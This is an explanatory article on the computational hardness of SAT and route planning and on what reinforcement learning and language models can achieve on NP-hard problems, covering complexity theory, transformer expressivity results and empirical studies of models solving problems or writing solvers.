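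Random formulas are also hard when they have a critical number of clauses, about 4.27 per variable for 3-SAT. Random formulas with fewer clauses almost always have a solution, and those with more almost never do. *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Vyas and Williams, 2020) cites a long-standing conjecture that formulas at this threshold are the hardest random ones. Proving that one of them has no solution can be infeasible even with well under a thousand variables. Vyas and Williams also warn against calling satisfiability a "solved problem" in practice, since engineers may in future need to solve very different formulas.

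### Faster computers and better solvers

In their main experiment, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider measured how much of the progress on practical formulas came from hardware. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

The oldest solver, GRASP, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and 76 on one twenty years newer. The best old solver solved 93 on the new computer, while the best new solver solved 106 on the old one. New solvers on the new computer solved between 188 and 195.

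This experiment shows that hardware and algorithms reinforce each other, because the newer solvers solved about 80 to 120 more formulas on the faster computer. Such gains are possible because the time needed for many practical formulas grows much more slowly than 1.307^n. The conclusion by Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) that progress in algorithms "dominates" is too strong, because the newer solvers had only a slight lead and developers had often tuned their solvers on this set of formulas.

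Using many processors at once has brought less. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a German research group that took part in the 2026 SAT Competition, gives the following results for the best solver in each category:

| Processor cores | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 800 | 200 seconds | 301 |

The last two rows are for the same solver. With 800 cores, it could use five times as much total processor time as with 32, but it solved only one more formula. It did so with a fifth of the waiting time, which is valuable. Learned clauses are one reason the gain is small. They let a single solver skip large parts of the search, so dividing the work between machines is difficult unless the machines keep exchanging clauses.

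The runner-up with 32 cores solved 282, so the choice of solver mattered more than the extra 768 cores. The winners on one core and on 32 both used symmetry breaking. If a delivery company has ten identical vans, for example, swapping their routes turns one plan into up to 3.6 million equivalent ones. Extra clauses can rule out all but a few of them before the search begins. (Language models have recently started to improve solvers as well.)

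The totals depend on which formulas the organisers choose. The SAT Competition asks each team to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten of these must be solvable by the team's own solver without being too easy, so formulas that nobody can solve are less likely to appear.

### The shortest tour of Sweden

For Helsgaun's tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, proving that the answer was the best took far more computing time than finding a good one. The University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log* begins in August 2001 with a tour of 855,683 units, 0.01% longer than the optimum of 855,597. Finding that tour had taken about five and a half days on a single processor. Helsgaun and others shortened it five more times by March 2003. Proving that no shorter tour exists took 85 years of processor time.

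The proof used a program called Concorde, which relies on linear programming. The program can assign each road any fraction between 0 and 1, rather than having to decide whether a tour uses it. The fractions at each place must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. To prevent separate loops, the fractions on the roads out of any group of places must add up to at least 2. Every real tour obeys these rules, so the length of the shortest fractional solution is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

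The program raises the bound by adding more rules that every tour obeys but the current fractional solution breaks. When this stops helping, it picks a road and splits the problem into two subproblems, one in which the tour must use that road and one in which it must not. It then handles each subproblem the same way.

The researchers made five such runs. They stopped each of the first four early and used the rules it had discovered to give the next run a better start, as the University of Waterloo describes:

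| Run | Subproblems | Lower bound | Possible saving on Helsgaun's tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,011 | 855,493 | 104 units |
| 2 | 2,965 | 855,528 | 69 |
| 3 | 10,355 | 855,579 | 18 |
| 4 | 14,367 | 855,583 | 14 |
| 5 | 167,263 | 855,597 | 0 |

The last run finished in January 2004, and the researchers spent until May checking the nearly 15 million rules used. The final increase in the bound, from 855,595 to 855,597, took about eight years of processor time. According to the University of Waterloo's *Finding the Sweden Tour*, the researchers would not have attempted this without already knowing Helsgaun's tour.

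The researchers predicted that further progress would depend much more on better methods than on better hardware. Later records support this. In 2016 they solved a tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States, using about 231 years of processor time and 830,505 subproblems. In 2025 they solved a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, using about 44 years of processor time and 2,121 subproblems, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. For the Korean tour, they searched longer for useful rules and tested 16 ways of making each split before choosing one.

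The number of possible tours of the Korean bars is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* contrasts this with a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right if the laptop checks every route. A method from the 1960s, which builds up the best routes through smaller sets of cities, needs about two billion steps for 22 cities, which would take a laptop a few seconds. But it would be far too slow for the Korean bars, because its running time grows roughly as 2^n, where n is the number of stops.

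Helsgaun found a Korean tour within 0.1% of the optimum an hour after receiving the data, and an optimal one the next day. Proving that it was optimal took until March. The researchers can't tell whether their improved methods will work as well on other maps or just happened to suit this one, because they don't have enough computing time to run the comparison.

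## What reinforcement learning can change in principle

On worst-case formulas, lowering the base of the exponential helps more than using a faster computer, and reinforcement learning is one way to look for a lower base. Developers use a lot of computing power once, to train a network that then answers new questions quickly. Training selects one network from those possible with a given size and running time, so it can't produce a network that does something none of them can do.

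### Training as work done in advance

In practice, a neural network's weights stay fixed once it is in use, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. To answer a question, the network carries out a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons. A chip does all of these with "and", "or" and "not" gates, so a trained network amounts to a circuit, much like one an engineer has wired by hand.

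A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a method for inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve when the number of gates in each circuit is at most a fixed power of the input length. The definition limits the size of each circuit but not the computation used to find it, so training could use any amount of computing power.

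P/poly therefore contains all of P and even some undecidable problems. One example is deciding, given a string of n ones, whether program n in a numbered list of all computer programs ever stops. No algorithm can do this for every n, but the circuit for length n only has to output one stored bit.

Leonard Adleman proved that P/poly also contains every problem that a fast randomised algorithm can solve. Repeating such an algorithm enough times brings its chance of error on any input of length n below 1 in 2^n. At least one sequence of random choices then gives the right answer on all 2^n inputs of that length, and a designer could build that sequence into the circuit. Sampling several answers from a model therefore doesn't get around the limits of P/poly.

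Nobody knows whether 3-SAT is in P/poly. If it were, all of NP would be too, and Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. This hierarchy extends NP, whose problems ask whether there is something that passes a quick check. The second level contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes the check?", such as whether some circuit with at most k gates gives the same output as a given circuit on every input. A counterpart at the same level contains questions that start with "for every". Higher levels alternate "there is" and "for every" more times. A collapse to the second level would mean that two alternating phrases are enough to express every problem in the hierarchy. Most theorists believe instead that each level contains problems that the levels below it don't.

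The proof first shows that if small circuits can decide whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution, somewhat larger ones can find a solution. As with the probability estimates for Bayesian networks, we fix the variables one at a time, but here we check whether the formula still has a solution.

Some questions have the form "for every x, is there a y that passes the check?" Finding y for a given x is a problem in NP, so a small circuit can produce y from x. We can therefore ask instead, "is there a small circuit D that produces, for every x, a y that passes the check?" The two questions have the same answer, because a correct circuit finds a suitable y whenever one exists, and no circuit can produce one for an x that has none. We don't need to know which circuit is correct, because the check rejects any wrong y.

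This turns a question of the form "for every, there is" into one of the form "there is, for every". In a longer question, such as "is there a w such that for every x there is a y", the swap puts two "there is" phrases side by side, where they can be merged into one. Repeating the swap shortens every question in the hierarchy to two phrases.

Even if P ≠ NP, small circuits for 3-SAT might exist that no fast program can construct, and reinforcement learning with enormous computing power might find them. Karp and Lipton's theorem makes such circuits unlikely but doesn't rule them out. It also applies only to circuits that are correct on every formula, as formulas get longer without limit. Nobody has proved that a network of modest size can't solve every formula with 100 variables, or most formulas of any length.

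### Models that reason in text

Language models are transformers, a type of network that reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and produces the next one. In each pass, the text goes through the same number of layers, regardless of its length. A reasoning model writes many tokens before its answer and reads each one back in, so it can perform more operations in sequence.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested how much writing out intermediate steps helps small transformers work out the result of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Some of the transformers wrote down the arrangement after each step, and they did well. Others received the same intermediate results during training but had to answer without writing them down. This second group mostly scored about 20%, no better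 than guessing, so seeing the steps in training didn't make up for not writing them out when answering.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer's power depends on how many tokens it may write. The table combines their results with related ones:

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
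|---|---|
| none | only problems that polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| proportional to n | everything that takes about n steps, nothing that needs much more than n^2 |
| polynomial | exactly the problems in P |
| polynomial, with a different transformer for each n | exactly the problems in P/poly |
| unlimited | everything that any computer can solve |

To show that transformers can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal construct one that carries out any given polynomial-time algorithm, generating one token per step. Each token records what the algorithm has just changed in its memory. When the algorithm needs to read a place in memory, the transformer looks back to the latest token that records a change there.

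An ordinary computer can simulate the transformer in a number of steps roughly proportional to N^2, where N is the total number of tokens in the input and the reasoning. This is because the transformer makes N passes, and each pass looks back at no more than N tokens. If N is polynomial in the input length, so is N^2, and the transformer can't solve any problem outside P.

This upper limit holds for every possible setting of the weights, as long as the numbers inside the transformer don't have too many digits. So if P ≠ NP, reinforcement learning can't produce a transformer that solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomially many tokens. The construction for problems in P needs more assumptions, including an idealised way of looking back at earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the construction doesn't show that training would find suitable weights.

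Training a larger model for longer formulas doesn't remove the obstacle. Li and colleagues proved the equivalence with P/poly by having a transformer compute a circuit at one token per gate, so Karp and Lipton's theorem also applies to a series of growing models. Letting a model run other programs doesn't help either if those programs take polynomial time in total.

With exponentially many tokens, a transformer can solve 3-SAT. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes one that guesses values in its reasoning text, works out what follows and undoes the last guess after a contradiction. On hard formulas this text becomes extremely long. Even if a model wrote only one token for each of PPSZ's 1.307^n steps, writing a thousand times as many tokens would let it handle only 26 more variables. The tokens also have to advance the search. *Rethinking the Unsolvable* (2025) calls tokens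 that do this core tokens and separates them from filler and self-correction, which make the text longer without making the model more powerful.

Longer reasoning does help with some problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even a slight increase in the permitted number of tokens, say from n^2 to n^2.02, lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before. Merrill and Sabharwal's results already implied this for very large increases, such as from n^2 to n^18. Le and colleagues showed that if a slight increase made no new problems solvable, the next one wouldn't either, and so on until the increases added up to a very large one, which would contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's results.

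Their theorem doesn't show how many tokens 3-SAT needs. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), proving that some problem needs many more than n tokens would also prove a limit on ordinary computers of a kind that theorists have found extremely difficult to establish, even for NP-complete problems. The argument that short reasoning texts can't solve 3-SAT therefore relies on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

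### What a learned rule can save

Most formulas that people want to solve are far from the worst case, and training can help a great deal with these. Suppose a factory uses a solver to plan its schedules, and each path through the search involves 100 true-or-false guesses. If the solver has to try both values for every guess, there are 2^100 paths.

Reinforcement learning could reward the solver for shorter searches on the factory's past schedules. Suppose the solver learns a rule that, at nine guesses out of ten, correctly identifies one of the two values as one that cannot lead to a solution. It then tries one value at 90% of the guesses and two at the other 10%, for an average of 1.1, called the effective branching factor. After 100 guesses, the search has about 14,000 paths (1.1^100) instead of 10^30.

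The saving depends heavily on how often the rule works:

| Guesses at which the rule excludes a value | Effective branching factor | Paths after 100 guesses | Time at a billion paths a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 14,000 | 14 millionths of a second |
| 80% | 1.2 | 83 million | 0.08 seconds |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 × 10^17 | 13 years |
| 0% | 2 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A rule that does slightly worse on a new kind of formula can therefore lose most of its value. For example, a timetable may have one variable for each combination of a lecture and a time slot. With 20 slots, only one variable in 20 is true in any solution, so a solver trained on timetables may learn to guess "false" first. If we negate every variable in the formula, it stays exactly as hard to solve, but 19 variables in 20 are now true, so the learned guess is wrong 95% of the time.

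A mistake can also lose the solution if the solver discards values for good. If the rule discards 90 values on the way to the only solution and each decision is 99% reliable, the solver has only about a 40% chance of keeping that solution. Using the rule only to decide which value to try first is safer. But that order doesn't matter when the formula has no solution, because the solver has to rule out both values. The rule would then have to save time in other ways, for instance by choosing variables that lead to contradictions sooner.

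Even with a branching factor of 1.1, the number of paths grows exponentially, reaching about 10^41 after 1,000 guesses. No known theorem excludes a rule that achieves 1.1 on every 3-SAT formula, although this would be far better than the proven 1.307. Karp and Lipton's theorem makes it unlikely that a network of polynomial size could compute a rule that keeps the number of paths polynomial on every formula.

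### Why rewards are rare

Reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from if every attempt scores 0. This happens easily with 3-SAT when only a full solution earns a reward. Randomly chosen values satisfy a clause of three different variables with probability 7/8, so they satisfy 400 random clauses with probability (7/8)^400, or about 6 × 10^-24. If those clauses involve 100 variables, an untrained model that guesses their values at random would almost certainly earn no reward in a trillion attempts.

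Trainers can begin with smaller formulas. With 10 variables and 40 random clauses, about one guess in 200 succeeds, which is enough to learn from, though what the model learns may not carry over to larger formulas. Trainers can also reward the share of clauses satisfied. Random guesses satisfy seven-eighths of the clauses on average, but by Håstad's theorem, guaranteeing any fixed margin above that is NP-hard. The branching rule is easier to train because every finished search has a length to compare, as every tour does in route planning.

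### When reinforcement learning is itself intractable

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, used rare rewards to prove that learning a good policy can be as hard as solving NP-complete problems. They turn a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution into a game. Each state of the game is a setting of the formula's v variables. The player sees the first clause that fails and flips one of its three variables, as in Schöning's random walk. The game ends when the player finds the solution or has made H moves. It then pays out 1 with probability

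(1 − (l + k)/(H + v))^r

and 0 otherwise. Here l is the number of moves made, k is the number of variables that still differ from the solution, r is a whole number that sets the difficulty, and H = v^r. If the formula has no solution, the payout is always 0.

With 100 variables and r = 8, a player who finds the solution within 100 moves is almost certain to get a reward. A player who runs out of moves gets one with probability at most 10^-112, so a good policy must find the solution.

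We can run this game without knowing the solution, because the moves depend only on the clauses. We can't calculate the reward for a player who runs out of moves, but we can always give 0, which will almost never change the rewards a polynomial-time learner receives. A fast learning algorithm would therefore solve these formulas. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani had already proved that a fast randomised algorithm for formulas with at most one solution would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

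The theorem holds under conditions that look favourable to the learner:

- Each action always leads to the same next state, and there are only two actions to choose from. (Two choices in a row can replace a choice between three variables.)
- The learner can look up any state and describe it with d known numbers, called features.
- The highest expected reward obtainable from any state, or after any action, is a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights throughout.
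- The maximum number of moves is at most proportional to d.
- The learner only needs a policy whose expected reward is within 1/4 of the best, and it may fail one time in ten.

Even so, no randomised algorithm can do this in time polynomial in d unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a fast randomised algorithm that never wrongly answers yes and, when the correct answer is yes, gives it at least half the time. Theorists doubt that NP = RP for much the same reasons they doubt that P = NP.

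A polynomial number of observations contains enough information to determine a good policy, but the learner has no fast way to work that policy out, because the unknown weights encode the solution to the formula. The difficulty also depends on the reward being random. If the reward were the exact value of the expression above, a player who ran out of moves could calculate k, change one variable in the next game and see whether k fell. Earlier work had shown that when rewards are not random, learning takes time proportional to only d × H.

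*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger bound for three actions and a margin of 1/8. It assumes the randomised version of ETH, under which even randomised algorithms can't solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. The learner then needs time that grows exponentially in roughly the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) uses the same hypothesis in a related setting. If the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 are correct, this hypothesis is false and the exponential bounds no longer follow. The 2022 theorem would still apply, because it assumes only that NP ≠ RP.

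These results, like the theorems about inference and planning, are about the worst case. Kane and colleagues ask whether training game-playing systems has to take so much computation, and mention that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trained on 5,000 specialised chips for 13 days. Their theorem shows that no fast method can learn every game that meets their conditions, but it doesn't establish how hard Go or any other particular game is to learn.

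### Finding a new algorithm

A model can also write a new algorithm instead of solving formulas itself. The limits on transformers don't apply to this in the same way, because the model writes the algorithm only once, and the number of tokens this takes doesn't depend on the length of the formulas people later give it. Schöning's random walk, for example, takes only a few lines to write down. The algorithm can then run on other computers for as long as their owners allow.

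If P ≠ NP, neither a person nor a model will find a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. But neither P ≠ NP nor Karp and Lipton's theorem rules out algorithms that take 1.2^n steps, or even subexponential ones. The algorithms announced in October 2026 are claimed to be subexponential.

Reinforcement learning can reward this kind of work too. A program can time a proposed algorithm on sample formulas, but that doesn't guarantee its speed on others. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, can confirm a bound on the running time for all formulas. Such rewards may be very rare, since most attempts at a new proof fail. But one success is enough, because anyone can then use the algorithm, whereas a network that solves formulas directly has to succeed again on every new one.

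## How trained models perform on NP-hard problems

Researchers have trained models to answer NP-hard problems directly and to write programs that answer them. The direct answers have mostly been worse than those of simple classical programs. The programs written by models have done better, and language models have recently improved some of the fastest SAT solvers. These experiments measure how often a method finds exact or good answers to particular instances, usually within a time limit, and none of them tests for a polynomial-time method.

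### Early neural route-finders

In 2016 Irwan Bello, Hieu Pham and colleagues at Google trained a neural network with reinforcement learning to plan round trips between cities. The network reads the cities' positions and picks one city at a time to visit, and a shorter tour earns a higher reward. In 2018 Wouter Kool and colleagues in Amsterdam improved on this with a network similar to a transformer. Its tours of 100 random cities were within a few per cent of the shortest.

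These answers were good but came without a guarantee. The networks usually did worse on maps much larger than those in training, and they didn't beat the best classical programs. Concorde, which proved that Helsgaun's tour of Sweden was optimal, can find the shortest tour of 100 cities and prove that it is the shortest in about a second. Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, add that a network has to run again for every new instance, whereas a program can work without the network.

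Some claims for neural methods also rested on weak comparisons. In 2022 Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi examined a report that graph neural networks, which pass information along the lines of a graph, match or beat existing solvers on independent set. They tried a simple greedy method that repeatedly picks a point with few lines and discards its neighbours. It found much better solutions than the network, and on graphs with a million points it was about 10,000 times as fast. That network was trained without reinforcement learning, but the question of whether the baseline was strong enough also applies to the newer work.

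### Language models that answer directly

A language model can read an NP-hard problem as text, reason about it and write an answer that a program can check. In *NP-Engine*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on ten tasks, including the travelling salesman problem, knapsack, independent set and meeting scheduling. For each task, they wrote a program to generate instances, another to check answers, and a simple heuristic program whose answers served as the standard of quality.

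In route planning, the score for a valid tour is the length of the heuristic program's tour divided by the length of the model's, so a tour twice as long as the program's scores 0.5. The model loses 1.5 points for a tour that leaves out a city. It also gains or loses one point depending on the format of its answer. Training began with easy instances, and the model could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer during training.

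The test had 100 instances of each task, somewhat larger than those in training. For example, the travelling salesman instances had 45 to 55 cities, and the subset-sum instances had 15 to 20 numbers. Twenty numbers have only about a million subsets, so an ordinary program could check them all in a fraction of a second.

After training, 93.1% of the model's answers were valid, up from 29.6%, compared with 91.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3. Answers were also scored for quality, with 0% for an invalid answer and 100% for one as good as the heuristic program's. The model's average score rose from 14.6% to 46.6%, compared with 76.9% for o3 and 79.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking.

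Nearly all of the model's gain came from obeying the rules of each task more often. Dividing the quality score by the share of valid answers gives the approximate quality of the valid answers alone:

| Tasks | Valid answers, before and after training | Quality of valid answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 11% → 90% | 28% → 31% |
| Scheduling | 40% → 85% | 50% → 51% |
| Dividing a graph in two | 67% → 99% | 51% → 54% |
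| Subset selection | 27% → 94% | 57% → 84% |
| Route planning | 4% → 98% | 29% → 29% |

Only subset selection, which includes knapsack, shows a large gain in quality. The comparison may slightly understate the trained model's gains, because the untrained one may have given valid answers mainly to the easiest instances. But the reward also makes this result more likely, because turning an invalid answer into a valid one gains more than 1.5 points, while improving a valid answer can gain at most 1.

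In a separate run, Li and colleagues trained the model only on the travelling salesman problem. Every tour it produced in the test was valid, but the quality score was 29%, meaning the tours were typically over three times as long as the heuristic program's. If the cities were scattered at random over a square, visiting them in random order would score about 22%.

The heuristic program is a modest standard. It builds a tour by going to the nearest unvisited city, then makes local improvements until it finds no more or runs out of time. The trained model is better than some other language models at producing valid answers, but it is far behind this simple classical method and further behind Concorde.

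*NP-Engine* also reports that the training raised the model's average score on five general benchmarks from 50.4 to 53.6. The largest gain, 6.1 points, was in following instructions, which fits the finding that the model mainly learned to obey rules. The gain of 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, amounts to about eight questions and could easily be chance.

*Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same ten tasks and headline scores under a new name, so it doesn't independently confirm the results. In new experiments, giving better answers higher rewards improved solutions by 28.8% compared with a reward that only distinguished right from wrong. Mixing in mathematics problems raised the quality score to 51.3%, while the share of valid answers fell slightly to 91.3%.

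The abstract of *Forge* exaggerates the model's lead over GPT-4o. It says 29.6% of GPT-4o's answers were valid, but in *NP-Engine* that is the untrained Qwen model's score. GPT-4o scored 62.1%, as the introduction to *Forge* correctly states. The introduction also calls a valid route three times longer than necessary "functionally useless", a standard by which most of the trained model's tours would be useless too.

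### Random 3-SAT near the threshold

With 3-SAT, a model can't earn partial credit for a valid but mediocre answer. Random formulas are hardest near the threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, where solvable formulas abruptly become rare. (That a fixed threshold exists for every clause length was long a conjecture. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, recounts that a mathematician named Carenini recently proved it, and that an OpenAI model produced another proof shortly afterwards.)

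In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave language models about 5,000 random formulas with at most ten variables. In one version, each formula became a puzzle about ordering food for a group. Each person had up to three likes and dislikes, and the model had to satisfy everyone or recognise that this was impossible. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it.

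DeepSeek R1 was more accurate near the threshold than the other models were far from it. Its written reasoning resembled a solver's search, with guesses, contradictions and backtracking. R1 and V3 started from the same base model, and DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to make R1 reason at length. So the difference between them is good evidence that such training can teach a model to search, even though DeepSeek hadn't designed R1 for this test. R1 still often failed to solve hard formulas that had solutions.

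These formulas are tiny. Ten variables have 1,024 possible settings, which a simple program can check in under a millisecond. In *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5 and o3 both solved a slightly larger formula, with 12 variables and 52 clauses, by systematic search. The longer answer took 4,215 tokens. One success each on a formula with 4,096 possible settings doesn't show how either model would do with 50 variables.

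The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Hazra and colleagues' test also could not have shown a model beating a classical solver, because the correct answers came from one, MiniSat. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), which examines how models' accuracy changes as formulas grow, also uses MiniSat for the correct answers. When a model can run programs, there is little practical reason to have it search for solutions itself rather than run a solver.

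### Training a model to write a solver

Massoudi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write a solver that works for a whole family of problems. Their main problem is to choose items from a list. Each item has its own value, and some pairs are worth more or less together than separately. Some items require others, some exclude each other, and there are limits on how many one can choose. The researchers made these pair effects large, so that an item that looks valuable by itself is often a bad choice.

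They started from a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for programming and trained it for about four hours on 12 chips. Most of the reward depended on the quality of the program's answer, and this part was zero if the answer broke any constraint. They tested the model on 1,000 instances it hadn't seen, with a limit of five seconds for each. CP-SAT, the classical solver in the comparison, is part of OR-Tools, Google's free optimisation toolkit. The gap in the table is the average distance from the best answer that any method found, counting only valid answers.

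| Method | Valid answers | Gap | Processor time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-SAT | 98.3% | 1.0% | 1.2 seconds |
| Trained model's programs | 97.8% | 5.0% | 0.19 seconds |
| Local search | 98.3% | 10.0% | 0.17 seconds |
| Greedy method | 98.3% | 22.8% | 0.001 seconds |
| Untrained model, best of 64 programs | 85.6% | 28.7% | 17 seconds |

The times don't include how long the language model takes to write its programs. In this test the trained model wrote a new program for each instance, so a user would have waited much longer than 0.19 seconds. But the researchers also picked one program from each of three training runs and used it unchanged on all the test instances. These fixed programs gave valid answers 97.9% of the time, with an average gap of 4.3%. A program the researchers wrote by hand using the same general method had a gap of 5.3%.

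That method is simulated annealing. The program makes small random changes to its current selection and keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it can move on from a selection that no single change can improve. The probability of keeping such a change is e^(d/T), where d is the change in score (a negative number) and T is a "temperature" that gradually falls.

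In many of its attempts at simulated annealing, the untrained model mistakenly calculated d by comparing the new score with the best score so far instead of the current score. Suppose the best score so far is 100, the current score is 80 and T is 10. A change that raises the score to 85 is an improvement, so a correct program always keeps it. The faulty program calculates d as −15 and keeps the change only 22% of the time, so it tends to get stuck.

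Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model produce its best existing answers more often. To test this, Massoudi and colleagues collected 191,699 different programs from the untrained model and held a tournament among them. The best program had a gap of 24%. On this problem, training produced programs that the untrained model almost never wrote, if it wrote them at all.

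The result depended on the researchers' choices. The reward penalised programs that only sorted the items by value, because the untrained model tended to write these. The gap rose to 35% without this penalty and related hints, and to 31% with a different way of scaling the score. So some of the knowledge of what makes a good solver came from people.

The test instances came from the same benchmark as the training instances, so the results show that a program can be reused, but not that it would work as well on much larger or different problems. Massoudi and colleagues trained the model in a similar way on job-shop scheduling, where each job passes through several machines in a set order. Its programs beat simple heuristics with an average gap of 6.1%, but OR-Tools did better. In both cases the trained model produced good answers without a guarantee and didn't match the strongest classical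 solver on quality. Its advantage over CP-SAT was speed once the program existed.

For many practical problems, nobody knows the best answer or has a strong solver to compare with. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can work without either. The model writes several programs for the same task, and the reward depends on how the programs rank against each other on each instance. If the reward used raw scores, an instance with scores in the thousands would count for far more than one with scores in the tens.

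Two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters were trained on 12 tasks from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest in which entrants look for good answers to hard optimisation problems. Their rating rank on a benchmark of such tasks improved by 8.9% and 9.4%. They also solved an average of 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points more problems on ordinary programming benchmarks. Training with raw scores improved the contest rating too, but not performance on ordinary programming. Each model was compared only with itself before training, so these results don't show how its programs would do against specialised solvers.

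### Handing the problem to an established solver

A language model can also describe a problem to an existing solver, which then does the search. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared this with letting the model design its own search. They created 4,577 instances of various sizes from 100 problems, including scheduling, packing and puzzles. Each model wrote one program per problem, with up to four rounds of corrections, and the program had 256 seconds for each instance.

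The models could write their own search in Python, describe the problem to OR-Tools through Python, or describe it in MiniZinc, a language made for stating such problems. The MiniZinc version also used OR-Tools to find the answer. The table shows the share of instances each model's programs solved correctly:

| Model | Own search in Python | OR-Tools through Python | OR-Tools through MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
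| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63% | 70% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 72% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29% | 44% | 30% |

The test measures exact answers to individual instances. For the 42 optimisation problems, a program had to find the optimum, so an answer 1% worse counted as a failure. Programs with their own search often returned near-optimal answers, which might have satisfied a dispatcher. They were also more likely to return a wrong answer without warning. Between 14% and 39% of the answers they returned were wrong, compared with 11% to 16% for programs using OR-Tools through Python and 8% to 11% for those using MiniZinc.

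MiniZinc's low totals probably reflect the models' lack of practice with the language, since the solver behind it was the same. The programs that used OR-Tools through Python gave wrong answers mainly because they mistranslated the problem. Wang and colleagues examined 750 of these answers and found a faulty translation behind every one. For example, one program treated the travelling purchaser problem as a tour of all the markets, although the buyer only needs to collect a list of goods as cheaply as possible and can skip some markets.

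The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt that also asked for efficient search. The typical speed-up was only 3% to 12%, and many instances took longer. The share of correct answers changed little for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell from 44% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools through Python.

One cause was that models added limits they hadn't checked. Suppose a model limits a schedule to 40 hours, but the shortest possible one takes 42. The solver will then report that no schedule exists. Wang and colleagues call this the "heuristic trap" and advise using the language model to state the problem and an established solver to search for a solution. They note that their conclusion doesn't cover systems that generate many candidate programs and keep the best.

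Language models may also be able to help choose a solver. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) found that models often fail to calculate basic features of an instance. But the models' internal representations could be used to predict which algorithm would do best about as well as expert-designed features.

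### Agents that improve SAT solvers

A system that can test each change on hundreds of formulas is less likely to fall into the heuristic trap, because it can discard changes that don't help. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, NVIDIA's SATLUTION. It started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. One language model planned a change, and another edited the solver's tens of thousands of lines of code. The system then tested the new solver on the 400 formulas from that year's competition, using 800 computers.

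The system also checked the solvers' solutions and their proofs that some formulas had no solution. Over 70 rounds, it discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed these checks and nine that were much slower. The feedback changes the code and a set of written rules for the agents, such as which past mistakes to avoid. The language models' internal numbers stay fixed, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

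Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on formulas from the 2025 competition, which the system hadn't used. With the standard limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, its three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas. The competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. All these counts come from runs on NVIDIA's own computers, so they aren't directly comparable with the official results, in which the winner solved 327 and the runner-up 321.

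Here language models beat the best classical solvers at solving individual instances exactly. The gain also carried over to formulas from a new year, so the system probably hadn't just tuned its solvers to the old ones. But the increase was 13 formulas, or about 4%, and the new solvers build on decades of human work.

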